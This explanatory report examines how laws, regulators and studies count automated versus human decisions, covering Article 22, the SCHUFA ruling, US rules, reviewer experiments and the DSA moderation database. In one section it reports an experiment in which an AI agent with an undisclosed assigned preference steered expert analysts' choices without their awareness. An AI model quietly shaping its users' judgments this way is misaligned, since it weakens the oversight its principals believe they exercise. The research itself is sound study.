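The *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, a self-assessment list from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, suggests tracking how often reviewers override the system, recording every override, capping each reviewer's workload per shift, and auditing a fixed sample of decision logs, such as 10%. It also suggests testing reviewers periodically without the system's help, which would show how often they agree with it on their own, and planting errors to record how many the reviewers catch. These last two measures would provide information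 that an override rate alone does not.

In the terms of Aghion and Tirole's model, the unaided test estimates the rate of agreement (α), and the planted errors estimate the share of cases that reviewers judge (E). If the lender planted 40 plainly wrong recommendations and its officers caught 10, E would be about 25%. This estimate would be too high if officers guessed which files were tests, or if planted errors were easier to spot than real ones.

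The EDPS does not intend the checklist as a test of legal compliance. It also warns that a system that needs frequent human intervention to work correctly should not be in use, so a high override rate is not a safer target than a low one.

An earlier paper, the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), takes a broader view. It says that a process is in effect automated if reviewers accept an output mainly because a machine produced it, and that there should be "a presumption of automation by default" where they rely heavily on recommendations. The paper disclaims any legal interpretation and does not argue that every recommendation system makes decisions. But a lender that adopted the presumption would treat its decisions on all 700 applications with a recommendation as automated unless it could show otherwise, which would bring the total to 900.

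### Software that chooses whom to check

Governments often use software to select people for closer inspection by staff. The same issue arises when the lender's system sorts applications before anyone decides them. In advice on Article 22, the Dutch regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024), accepted that public bodies may make automated risk selections without specific legislation, as long as they have examined and dealt with the risk of discrimination and people then assess each case meaningfully.

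In an August 2025 letter, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2025) restated the conditions. Significant consequences may follow only after meaningful human intervention, and selection must not automatically have other significant consequences. If software flagged a tax return and an inspector then read it, a human would have made the decision. But if the flag also froze the refund until the inspector had time to read the return, the freeze would be a significant consequence that nobody had decided on.

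The regulator had already raised concerns about the Dutch tax authority, the Belastingdienst. According to the authority's reply, one concern was that meaningful human intervention did not always follow a selection, or that the authority had not yet been able to demonstrate it. These are different failings, since an inspector may have studied the file without recording it. Someone counting automated decisions from outside the authority would have to decide how to classify a decision when that evidence is missing.

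### When a credit score is itself a decision

*OQ v Land Hessen*, often called the SCHUFA ruling, concerned a scoring system run by SCHUFA, a German agency that does not itself grant or refuse loans. It sells lenders scores that estimate the probability that a person will repay. A lender refused a loan to the woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA had passed on negative information about her. When she asked what data SCHUFA held, it told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It maintained that its business partners made the actual decisions.

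The CJEU disagreed, in three steps that follow the conditions of Article 22:

- The regulation does not define "decision", and it mentions measures as well as legal acts, so the word is broad enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness.
- Nobody disputed that SCHUFA calculated the score by automated profiling.
- The German court that referred the case had found that a bank refuses the loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low, so the score affects the applicant significantly.

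The court therefore held that when a score plays a "determining role" in granting credit, producing the score is itself an automated decision. It also relied on the law's purpose. If only the bank's act counted, SCHUFA would escape Article 22 even though its score had largely settled the matter. OQ could not then demand that SCHUFA explain the score's logic, and the bank could not explain it to her because it generally does not know how the score works.

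The court applied the word "solely", without loosening it, to an earlier act, the calculation of the score, in which no person takes part. What the bank's employee does afterwards matters only as evidence of how strongly the bank relies on the score. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, points out that the result therefore depends on a factual finding about lenders' behaviour.

Before the ruling, a refusal signed by a bank employee looked like a human decision by the bank. Now the same refusal can involve an automated decision by the agency. The agency cannot count such decisions from its own logs, because it would need to know what each lender did with each score. The same score could even count as a decision when it goes to a bank that always follows it but not when it goes to one that doesn't.

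The ruling also separates human involvement from reliance on a score, which the UK test treats together. Suppose a bank's officers study every file, and a good score predicts their conclusions so well that they refuse nearly everyone with a low score. Under the UK test, the officers are meaningfully involved. Under the SCHUFA reasoning, the bank may still draw strongly on the score, because the court relied on the pattern of refusals and did not ask how long anyone spent on a file. A high rate of agreement between the score and the officers is again ambiguous, but here the ambiguity tends to raise the count of automated decisions.

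The court set no percentage for "strongly", so a lender whose officers depart from the score in 5% of cases is probably within the ruling, while one at 30% is hard to classify. The finding about refusals concerned low scores, and a high score that only moves an applicant to the next stage may not determine anything. It is also unclear how far the reasoning applies to a lender that runs its own model. The court stressed that three parties were involved, and a lender with its own model has the information an applicant would ask for, so the gap in protection is smaller. A regulator might then ask how much the lender's officers contribute to the decision.

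### The proposal to reword Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that would simplify several EU digital laws. Member states, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, resisted some of these changes. The digital rights group EDRi found in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early Council compromise appeared to drop the changes to "the architecture of Article 22".

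The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a later draft dated 21 May, restates the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions and concentrates on the contract exception. Under its explanatory text, a firm may regard an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. If several automated methods would work equally well, the firm should use the least intrusive one.

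The Council of the EU announced its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reported the next day, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that talks with the European Parliament can start only once Parliament has agreed its own position. Article 22 therefore still applied in its original wording at that point.

The May text would change which automated decisions are lawful but not which decisions count as automated, so a lender could not use it to reclassify past cases. The number of automated decisions could still rise, because lenders that had kept an officer in the process for fear of breaking the law might remove the officer.

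### Replacement, principal basis and substantial factor

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22, and its states, cities and agencies have chosen different words.

California's privacy regulator adopted rules in 2025 for technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making in matters such as lending, housing, jobs and health care. Technology meets this definition when a business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, review it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. This test is close to the UK's. Businesses that already use such technology have until January 1, 2027 to comply.

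New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretion in hiring and promotion. Under the city's rule on the law, a tool meets this test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other single criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions based on human judgment or other factors.

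The federal government's test applies to its own agencies. A March 2024 memo from the White House budget office required agencies to take extra care with AI whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. An April 2025 memo replaced it and kept the phrase. Unlike the tests in Europe and California, this one does not exempt a system because a human oversees it. The system's output can still be a principal basis for a caseworker's decision even if the caseworker examines every file.

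Colorado's 2024 act on high-risk AI had the widest wording. It covered systems that make a consequential decision, such as one about a loan or a job, or are a "substantial factor" in making it. A substantial factor is generated by an AI system, assists in making the decision and is capable of altering the outcome. It doesn't have to actually alter the outcome, so the test covers many more decisions than a test of counterfactual influence would. Legislators postponed the act's start to June 30, 2026 and came under pressure to rewrite it, so the comparison below uses the 2024 text.

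The table applies each wording to the invented lender, ignoring the fact that some of these laws cover only hiring or only public agencies.

| Test | What brings an application in | Applications covered |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22, read literally | No person takes part | 200 (20%) |
| Article 22 with regulators' criteria, UK Article 22A, California | No person takes a meaningful part | About 690 (69%) |
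| New York City | The output outweighs every other criterion | 200 (20%) or 900 (90%) |
| US federal agencies | The output is a principal basis | Up to 900 (90%) |
| SCHUFA ruling | The lender draws strongly on an outside agency's score | 865 to 900 (86.5% to 90%) |
| Colorado, 2024 text | The output assists and could alter the outcome | 900 (90%) |

The SCHUFA row assumes that an outside agency produces the recommendations. Its lower figure excludes the 35 cases in which officers overrode the system, because a score the officer rejected can hardly have determined the result.

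The New York City row has two values because the count depends on the lender's written procedure. If officers must give the recommendation 40% of the weight, and income and repayment history 30% each, the law covers all 700 recommendations. If the weights are 32%, 34% and 34%, it covers none of them, provided that nobody uses the recommendation to overrule other conclusions. The officers might behave identically under both procedures.

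Colorado's 90% is higher than the 86.5% that seemed to be an upper limit in the previous section. That figure counted approvals, while Colorado's wording also covers the 35 recommendations that officers rejected, because each could have changed the outcome.

### Businesses covered by California's rules

California's regulator narrowed its definition while it was writing the rules. A 2024 draft also covered technology that "substantially facilitates" human decisions, meaning that its output is a key factor in them, but the regulator dropped this in 2025. That May, CalMatters, a state politics news organisation, reported that agency staff expected the narrower rules to exclude 90% of the businesses originally covered and to cut first-year compliance costs from $834 million to $143 million.

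No business had handed over less to its software in the meantime. The definition does not account for the whole drop, because the regulator removed some uses, such as certain kinds of advertising, at the same time.

The invented lender shows why the number of businesses covered is a poor guide to the number of decisions covered. It would count as one business under either draft, because its system decides 200 applications alone, but its covered applications would fall from about 900 to about 690. A second lender whose officers carefully reviewed every recommendation would drop out of the business count, and none of its applications would be covered.

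### Audits published under New York City's law

Local Law 144 requires employers that use a covered tool to commission a yearly bias audit and publish a summary. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers (under 5%) and notices from 13 telling candidates about the tools.

The 18 employers that published audits are not necessarily the only ones using AI to hire, and the other 373 did not necessarily break the law. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool "substantially assists" its recruiters, and one that decides it does not has nothing to publish. Some of the 391 may have used no such tool. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an audit is absent and an outsider cannot tell which of several explanations applies.

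Officials can disagree about who has complied even when they review the same material. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department that enforces the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

The published summaries must give the number of applicants assessed, which is close to a count of decisions. But an audit may use data pooled from several employers that share a tool, so the figure may not describe the employer that published it. It also counts the people the tool scored, not the hiring decisions that followed the score.

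### Federal inventories of AI uses

US federal agencies publish yearly lists of their AI uses. The first government-wide inventory for 2024 contained more than 1,700 entries, and agencies labelled 227 of them, about one in eight, as affecting rights or safety. The inventories exclude the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies.

The 2025 memo merged the separate labels for rights and safety into a single category, "high-impact AI", but kept the phrase "principal basis", so most of the total still depends on how agencies judge their own tools. An agency can take a fraud model off the high-impact list by deciding that it is only one input among several, even if staff use it exactly as before. A change in the total between 2024 and 2025 would mean little until someone matched the individual entries to separate new and retired systems from relabelled ones.

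Each entry is also a use, which may cover any number of decisions. A model that screens millions of benefit claims takes one line in the inventory, and so does a tool that a few analysts try out for a month. If the first were the only high-impact entry among a hundred, high-impact uses would make up 1% of the inventory, but that one system might account for nearly every decision that AI influenced at the agency.

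Firms and agencies rarely have to record decisions individually. One exception is in the EU, where online platforms log their content moderation decisions in a public database and mark whether they used automated means. The other laws leave the counting to whoever holds the logs, usually the organisation whose conduct the test is meant to judge.

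## Experiments and field records on people who approve AI recommendations

To tell whether a reviewer's signature is a decision, an observer has to know what the reviewer would have done without the AI's recommendation. Logs do not record this, but researchers can estimate it in experiments by varying the recommendation at random or withholding it from a random half of the cases.

### Analysts whose agents had a preference

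People usually assume that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make the decisions that matter, according to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026). Anthropic tested this assumption with its own coding agent, Claude Code. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 professional analysts to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative and recommend whether to extend it. All the analysts had experience in causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect.

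Each analyst had to make four choices about method before giving the recommendation. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes some of the options. An analyst could measure a farm's productivity by its crop per hectare or by its crop per dollar of operating cost, and could either adjust for differences between the farms or compare how much each group had changed over time. The analyst also had to choose which farms to cover and how to weight the data. Competent analysts could reasonably choose either option each time.

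A coin flip decided which option the agent would favour on each point, and another decided which final recommendation it would favour. The agent had to make the best honest case for its side but change its position if the evidence went against it. The analysts did not know that anyone had assigned it a preference.

On the four points of method, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. They would have matched the coin about 50% of the time if the agent had had no influence. According to Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями*, agreement was highest on which measure of productivity to use (92%) and lowest on which farms to cover (81%).

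Under the no-sign-off definition, the analysts delegated none of these choices, because each took effect only when an analyst adopted it. The counterfactual-influence definition gives a much higher figure, which depends on the comparison used. Analysts were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when their agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative. If nobody picked an option just to defy the agent, about 72% of the choices would have been different had the coin landed the other way.

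The figure is lower when measured against the same analyst working alone. An unaided analyst would have matched the coin half the time by chance, so the agent changed at least 36% of the choices (86% minus 50%).

A log of these sessions would show an override rate of 14%. In the simplified version of Aghion and Tirole's model, where the reviewer and the system would disagree on half the cases, that rate implies that the analysts judged only 28% of the choices (0.28 × 0.5 = 0.14). A manager who saw only the log might take the same rate as a sign that the reviewers were independent.

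The model assumes anyone who judges a case sticks to their own view, and the trial cannot confirm this. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* objects that following a persuasive and methodologically sound argument does not mean giving up intellectual autonomy. An analyst who had no view on how to weight the data, heard a good case for one method and adopted it did exercise some judgement. The 72% therefore measures how far the agent's preference determined the outcome, and the share of choices that analysts approved without thinking could be much lower.

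Analysts who had already stated a preference switched 60% of the time when the agent argued for the other option and 6% of the time when it agreed with them. Because people sometimes change their minds without any pressure, comparing the two rates gives some idea of how strongly the agent influenced them.

The agent had less effect on the final recommendation. When it favoured extending the programme to all farms, 54% of analysts recommended this, against 36% when it favoured the alternative. Herdağdelen and colleagues estimate the effect at 17 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.069, so it is not clearly distinguishable from chance. TecnoAndroid notes that an analysis without adjustments gives a p-value of 0.037 and that both tests looked for an effect in only one direction.

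By that stage the analysts had a numerical estimate to compare with a threshold, a productivity gain of 3% to 4%, which left less room for argument. But the estimate depended on the four earlier choices. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's preferences on those choices alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or discontinue the programme, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. A firm that counted only the final recommendation as a decision would record weak influence by the agent and miss most of the ways it had already affected that recommendation.

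The analysts' own accounts revealed little of the agent's influence. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, and just over half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated points the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, and 15% mentioned the agent. According to Obozrevatel, the agent influenced the analysts who claimed the recommendation as their own about as much as it influenced those who credited the agent.

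The trial also had a comparison group that was not randomly assigned. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that 11 other analysts chose to work without AI. Their median time was 90 minutes, against 65 for the 50 analysts with an agent, and six of the 11 made serious errors of method, against three of the 50. The 11 had less experience on average, so these differences may have little to do with the agent, and their choices cannot show what the other 50 would have done alone.

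The researchers strengthened the agents' preferences to measure the effect, and an ordinary agent may press its view less. But the coin split the agents' preferences evenly between the two options. A commercial model with a mild preference for one method would favour that method for every analyst who used it, so the effects would add up instead of cancelling out.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, cites the 86% as a reason to doubt that formal human approval guarantees a human made the decision. The trial supports this general point, but its analysts were choosing between two defensible methods in a conversation with the agent. A manager who decides whether to release a model faces a different choice, often with more at stake and with colleagues who may object.

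### Advice that is wrong

Neither option in Anthropic's trial was a mistake, so the trial could not show whether people follow bad advice. Qazi, Ali, Khawaja and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose. The doctors had all trained in using AI, and they could consult recommendations from ChatGPT or ignore them. For half the doctors, the researchers put errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored about 73% on diagnostic reasoning, and the others about 85%.

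The other doctors had correct recommendations, so the gap combines the harm from misleading advice with the loss of useful advice. A third group working without recommendations would have separated the two. Even so, the errors would have done less harm if doctors had checked each recommendation thoroughly.

TecnoAndroid describes a larger study that Quattrociocchi, Marcoccia and Capraro released in July 2026. It covered 3,132 people in five experiments, none chosen for their expertise. They answered difficult questions and could always say that they did not know. When they saw deliberately wrong AI suggestions, far fewer admitted not knowing. Participants' accuracy fell to about a third of the level without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Paying for correct answers and penalising wrong ones reduced the effect only slightly.

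This kind of influence is easy to overlook in a log. A loan officer who would have asked an applicant for more documents may decide at once because the screen already shows an answer. The log would record an approval, but not that the officer would otherwise have waited.

### A risk score in a Wisconsin court

People do not always follow a recommendation so readily. In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers ran a field trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a score that estimates whether an arrested person will miss a court date or commit a new crime if released. Unlike the AI agents in Anthropic's trial, the PSA is a simple formula that adds up points for facts such as age and criminal record. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), by Imai and colleagues, describes how a second set of rules turns the scores into a recommendation, which the judge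 may accept, modify or ignore.

Over 30 months from 2017 to 2019, judges received the score in only some cases. A court employee numbered the cases in the order they arrived, and the number determined whether the judge received a score, so the assignment was close to random. The judge always had a police officer's sworn account of the incident and was legally required to weigh other factors, such as the person's ties to the community.

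Imai and colleagues found that giving judges the score had little overall effect on their decisions or on what the arrested people went on to do. The score may have made judges stricter with men it rated as risky and more lenient with women, but the evidence was only suggestive.

A later paper on the same trial, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), compares the PSA's recommendations with the judges' decisions. It reduces each case to two options, cash bail or a signature bond, which releases the person without a deposit. The judges' decisions matched the PSA's recommendation in about 75% of cases when they saw the score and about 70% when they did not.

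Field records almost never include that second figure. Nearly all the agreement between the judges and the score would have occurred anyway, but an auditor looking only at the cases with a score would see 75% agreement and a 25% override rate, and might conclude that the score was guiding most bail decisions. In the simplified model, α is 70% and the override rate is 25%, so the judges decided a little over 80% of the cases for themselves (0.25 ÷ 0.3). The same calculation gave 28% for Anthropic's analysts.

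The two trials differ in too many ways to show why. The agent did calculations for the analysts and argued with them, while the PSA was a sheet of paper with a few numbers. The judges made bail decisions every day and had their own evidence about each person. They also knew that the score came from a fixed formula, and they could look up most of the facts it used. The analysts faced a problem with no right answer and had never seen the data before.

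The Wisconsin result may also depend on the trial's design. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) points out that design can change how judges respond to a score. For example, a judge might come to rely on a score that appears in every case but not on one that appears in only half. The paper used the Wisconsin data to simulate judges who responded to the score in different ways, and measured how much the estimated effect changed. A small effect in a trial therefore does not guarantee a small effect once a court uses the score for everyone.

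Judges at a hearing also react to things that no file contains, such as what the arrested person says. *Triage Score* (2026) reports on a similar trial in four Utah counties, where judges used an online system to make the first decision on release from written files. Each file held the charges, the police account, the results of any criminal record search the judge chose to run and, in a random set of cases, the PSA. The researchers could therefore see everything the judge saw. A court with such a system could check how often judges ran a search before following the score, which is better evidence of independent review than a click on "approve".

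### Insurance claims, jobseekers and police protection

Outside experiments, most of the evidence comes from organisations whose records journalists, campaigners or regulators have made public. Several of the best-known cases do not involve AI in the usual sense.

Cigna, an American health insurer, used a system called PxDx to check the diagnosis on a claim against a list of diagnoses for which it would pay for the procedure. The news organisation ProPublica reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023) that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims using PxDx over two months in 2022, taking an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that he could submit 50 refusals in about 10 seconds.

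Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said that PxDx matches codes without using AI, speeds up payment for common, low-cost procedures, and does not deny anyone care because the reviews take place after treatment. If Cigna is right about the software, the 300,000 refusals do not belong in a count of decisions delegated to AI. But nobody can assess a medical claim in 1.2 seconds, so they are still a clear case of approval without judgement, and the people who wrote the list decided these claims.

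Patients sued, and in March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of their case go ahead. A California law in force since January 2025 requires a doctor or another licensed professional, not an AI tool, to decide whether treatment is medically necessary. A doctor who signs after 1.2 seconds might meet the wording of such a law unless a court also asked what the doctor had looked at.

From 2014, Poland's job centres used a system that scored jobseekers on their details and questionnaire answers, then put each person in one of three profiles, which determined the kinds of help on offer. The scoring rule did not learn from data. The labour ministry presented the system as a way to match help to people's needs, and clerks could change the result. They did so in well under 1% of cases, according to *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015).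 The clerks lacked time, worried about how their superiors would react, and tended to think the computer was objective.

The official rate may miss some of the clerks' influence. A clerk who thought someone deserved more help could have recorded an answer more generously during the interview, and the system would then have produced the desired profile without an override. In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled that the data the system could use had to be set out in an act of parliament, not a ministerial regulation. The government abolished the profiling in 2019.

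In Spain, police officers use VioGén, an interior ministry system, to estimate the risk that a woman who has reported a violent partner will be attacked again. Officers fill in a questionnaire, and a statistical formula produces a risk level that determines how much protection she gets. *An Algorithm Told Police She Was Safe. Then Her Husband Killed Her.* (Satariano and Toll Pifarré, New York Times, 2024) reports that, according to officials, officers accept the result about 95% of the time. The officials defended the system by saying that repeat attacks had become less common. The ministry introduced a new version, VioGén 2, in January 2025.

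The other 5% does not measure how often officers think for themselves, because they could raise VioGén's risk level but not lower it, as the Eticas Foundation noted in its 2022 external audit. If officers who studied a case found the level too high as often as too low, they would disagree with it in about 10% of cases, but the record would show only half of those disagreements. The restriction is a sensible safeguard for the women, since it stops an officer from reducing someone's protection on a hunch.

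### Recruiters and low-scoring candidates

The UK ICO's 2026 recruitment findings are the most direct official evidence on people who approve automated recommendations, though they do not include an override rate. Employers told the regulator that people made the decisions because managers reviewed the scores, usually on a dashboard, and then chose by hand whom to take forward. But the employers could not consistently show how they prevented managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applicants, and the regulator often saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at low-scoring candidates.

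In the ICO's example of red, amber and green scores, the manager had been trained to review every score, so the written procedure would have passed an inspection.

Suppose an employer has 1,000 applicants, and the tool marks 100 green, 200 amber and 700 red. The manager studies the green candidates and half of the amber ones, and rejects everyone else after a glance. The manager has clicked on all 1,000 decisions, so the share made without sign-off is zero. By the ICO's reasoning, software alone made about 800 of them. An employer that received twice as many weak applications would have a higher automated share, even if its manager worked just as hard.

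The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 British recruitment and human resources professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely. That is a share of respondents, so it doesn't measure how many candidates software rejected. It could also understate the practice, since employers tend to regard these tools as decision support. Someone who clicks "reject" on a list of red scores might honestly answer no to Zinc's question.

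These tools score candidates on their answers and tests, using weights that the recruiter sets for qualities such as adaptability. Some employers only filter by fixed criteria, which is closer to the Polish questionnaire than to an AI agent. The ICO wants developers to reconsider how they design and market the tools. Its more detailed draft guidance was still open for consultation when the findings came out.

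### Comparing the tests for a real decision

| Reviewers | Kind of software | Recommendations changed or rejected | Power to change the outcome | Evidence of unaided choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts in Anthropic's trial | AI agent | 14% | Yes | Some, from analysts who stated a preference first |
| Wisconsin judges | Points formula | About 25% | Yes | Yes, from cases without the score |
| Cigna doctors | Code matching | No figure | Yes | None |
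| Polish job-centre clerks | Points formula | Well under 1% | Yes | None |
| Spanish police | Statistical formula | About 5% | Upwards only | None |
| UK recruiters | Scoring tools | No figure | Yes | None |

#### Override rate

Careful reviewers also have a low override rate if the system is usually right. An accountant who checks every invoice that software flags as a duplicate will overrule hardly any of the flags.

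The rate at which clerks overrule a system can be suspiciously low. Suppose two clerks separately judge the same group of people, choosing between two options, and disagree on 10% of them. Any system must disagree with one of the clerks in each of those cases, so their average disagreement with it is at least 5%. If clerks working with the system overrule it in 0.5% of cases, they are not judging independently. They might be giving its answer some weight in doubtful cases, which is reasonable, or they might not be looking at the cases. A job centre could run this check with two clerks and a few hundred files, without knowing which answers were correct.

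Comparisons with other override rates are less useful because Wisconsin judges and Polish clerks faced different questions. The judges' 25% override rate would be alarming in the invoice example, where it would mean that either the software or the accountant was making many mistakes. Approval rates for coding agents are hard to interpret for the same reason.

#### Seconds per case

Review time is most informative when it is very short or very long. Cigna's average of 1.2 seconds per claim is too short for a medical judgement, whatever the doctors thought about the claims. But the average could include a few claims that a doctor did judge. If a doctor signed 99 refusals in a batch that took almost no time and spent two minutes on the hundredth, the average would still be 1.2 seconds.

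Long review times show much less than short ones. In Anthropic's trial, the analysts with an agent took a median of 65 minutes over the task and had the data, but still followed the agent's preferences on most points. A firm that set a minimum time per case would prevent the fastest approvals, but it would not know whether its staff spent the extra time thinking about the case or reading the system's reasons for its answer.

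#### Access to other information

Reviewers who see only the recommendation cannot judge the case, so this test identifies some arrangements that fail before anyone signs. It reveals little about those that pass. The recruiters in the ICO's example could open every candidate's answers, and did so for the ones with high scores. A count should depend on whether the reviewer used the information, which a system can record by logging the documents the reviewer opened. The Utah court system shows that this is practical, at least when all the evidence is on a screen.

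A record that someone opened a document is weak evidence of independent checking if the AI system chose or summarised the document's contents. For example, an analyst who checked an agent's work using only tables the agent had made would appear in the log as a careful reviewer.

#### Power to change the outcome

Formal power is the easiest test to apply because an auditor can find it in the procedure. Nearly everyone in the table had it, including the Cigna doctors and the Polish clerks, so it does not separate the judges who mostly decided for themselves from the clerks who almost never changed anything. It is more useful for detecting partial power, as in Spain, where a rule against lowering the risk level hid half of the possible disagreements.

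The clerks' worry about their superiors suggests that overruling the system could have consequences for them even if they are formally allowed to do it. An auditor would need to ask what happened to the last few people who overruled the system.

#### Decisions made before seeing the recommendation

In the most informative test, reviewers record their own choice before they see the recommendation. Their first choices show how often they agree with the system without its help, which is α in Aghion and Tirole's model, and any later switches show its influence. Anthropic's 60% and 6% come from a comparison of this kind.

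Having reviewers record their own view before they see the AI's recommendation has drawbacks. They must do all the work before they get any help, which removes much of the reason for buying the system, so a firm would probably use the test only on a sample of cases. Reviewers may also behave differently on those cases if they know which ones they are. The test also depends on reviewers having a view to record. Obozrevatel reports that experts often form one only as the analysis proceeds. An analyst forced to state a preference at the start might give a careless answer and later switch for good reasons.

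A switch is also ambiguous when there is no correct answer. If a doctor drops a diagnosis after seeing the system's and the first one turns out to have been right, the system did harm, but when an analyst switches from one reasonable method to another, there is no outcome to check. An experimenter can still find out how much the system decides in such cases by varying what it recommends, as the coin flips did. Planting flawed proposals, which Apollo Research suggests for reviewers at AI companies, would not reveal this, because an analyst could catch every planted error and still follow the agent whenever both options were sound.

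## Records of decisions executed automatically within set limits

In many fields, software completes most transactions without anyone's signature, inside limits that people wrote, and a log records each one. As with Alice's trading agent, it is unclear from the logs whether each decision belongs to the person who set the limit or to the system that acted. Regulators and companies that publish figures from these logs have answered this question differently. Much of the software is older and simpler than an AI agent, so the figures are better evidence of how classifying these transactions changes a count than of how much authority AI has.

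### Content moderation in the EU

The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms in the EU to give users a statement of reasons when they restrict content, for example by removing a post or a product listing. As *Trading nuance for scale* (2025) explains, the statements also go into a public database that the European Commission runs.

Each statement has two fields on automation. In the detection field, the platform answers yes or no to whether it used automated means to find the content. In the decision field, it chooses between fully, partially and not automated. The two answers can differ. In a sample record in the European Commission's *API and Schema*, the detection field is "No" because the report came from a trusted flagger, an organisation whose reports platforms must handle first, but the decision field is "partially". If software finds a post and a moderator then reads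 and removes it, the platform should enter "Yes" for detection and "not automated" for the decision.

In early September 2026, the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over the previous six months. Platforms had marked 43% of the decisions, or about 1.6 billion, as fully automated.

The 43% covers all platforms together, and one of them may dominate it. Google Shopping files the large majority of statements, nearly all for product listings it removes as out of scope, according to Maynard's personal blog post *DSA statements of reasons*. If Google Shopping files 60% of all statements, it must have marked 5% of its own decisions as fully automated if the other 366 platforms automated everything, and 72% if they automated nothing. We can therefore learn almost nothing from the overall figure about how Facebook or TikTok moderates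 posts. Finding out requires downloading the records and calculating a share for each platform.

On the same assumption, Google Shopping attributed at least 28% of its removals, about 3.6 million a day, partly or wholly to people. People are unlikely to have considered each of those products individually. Someone may have approved the removals in large batches, or the company may be counting the staff who wrote the rules. Because the calculation depends on a blogger's description of the data, it is a reason to check the records but not proof of misreporting.

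#### Inconsistent answers

Platforms have some room to interpret the decision field. The Commission's guidance says a decision is fully automated if "the entire decision-process was carried out without human intervention". *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023), an academic audit of the first 100 days of statements, found no definition of the decision process in the guidance. It suggests that this is the main reason platforms answered differently from one another and sometimes inconsistently themselves. Meta declared heavy use of fully automated decisions in its own transparency reports, but in the database it declared none for the same platforms and marked most decisions as partially automated.

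If the process begins when staff write a rule, such as a ban on selling weapons, people take part in every decision and none is fully automated. If it begins when the software encounters a particular listing, most removals could be fully automated. The 2023 audit recommends that the process include only the handling of the content or account that the statement is about. Decisions made under a human-written rule would then count as the software's, as they do in the ICO's treatment of recruitment tools. The audit also recommends replacing the yes-or-no answer on detection with the same three options as the decision field.

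In *Automated Transparency* (2024), Kaushal and colleagues studied 131 million statements from November 2023 and likewise found that the database's structure leaves platforms a lot of discretion. They also found that compliance remained problematic. Two later audits of moderation around elections, *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (2025) and *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026), describe the decision field as showing whether a decision was automatic or not. Anyone who reads it that way has to count each partially automated decision as one or the other. In Meta's early data, counting partially automated decisions as automated would have raised its automated share from zero to a majority.

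#### Copies and new posts

Even a better definition of the process would group different kinds of decision together. If a moderator removes a video and software then deletes 10,000 exact copies, the platform can mark all 10,000 removals as fully automated, although the moderator's judgement settled them. If a model decides that a new post is hateful, its removal gets the same label, although no person has judged that post or an identical one. If a count attributes decisions made within set limits to the person who wrote the rule, it is reasonable to attribute the copies' removal to the moderator, but much less reasonable to attribute the new post's removal to whoever wrote "no hate speech" in the terms of service.

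The database also covers only restrictions. When software scans a post and leaves it up, the platform files no statement, so the denominator excludes most of the software's decisions. The DSA also requires no statement for deceptive bulk advertising, which platforms tend to remove automatically, and this exemption probably lowers the automated share.

Outsiders can partly check a platform's answers because the DSA requires the largest platforms to publish how many moderators they have. If a platform with 500 moderators reported that people took part in 2 million decisions a day, each moderator would have had about seven seconds per decision in an eight-hour shift. That would suggest that moderators approved decisions without exercising judgement, or that one person handled thousands of cases at once.

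### Fully automated loans

Upstart's automation rate is the share of originated loans, excluding draws on its credit line, that required no involvement by Upstart's staff. The rate was 91% in the first half of 2026, down from 92% a year earlier, according to Upstart's quarterly report. For the third quarter, Upstart (2026) announced 574,089 loans and described "more than 90%" of its loans as fully automated.

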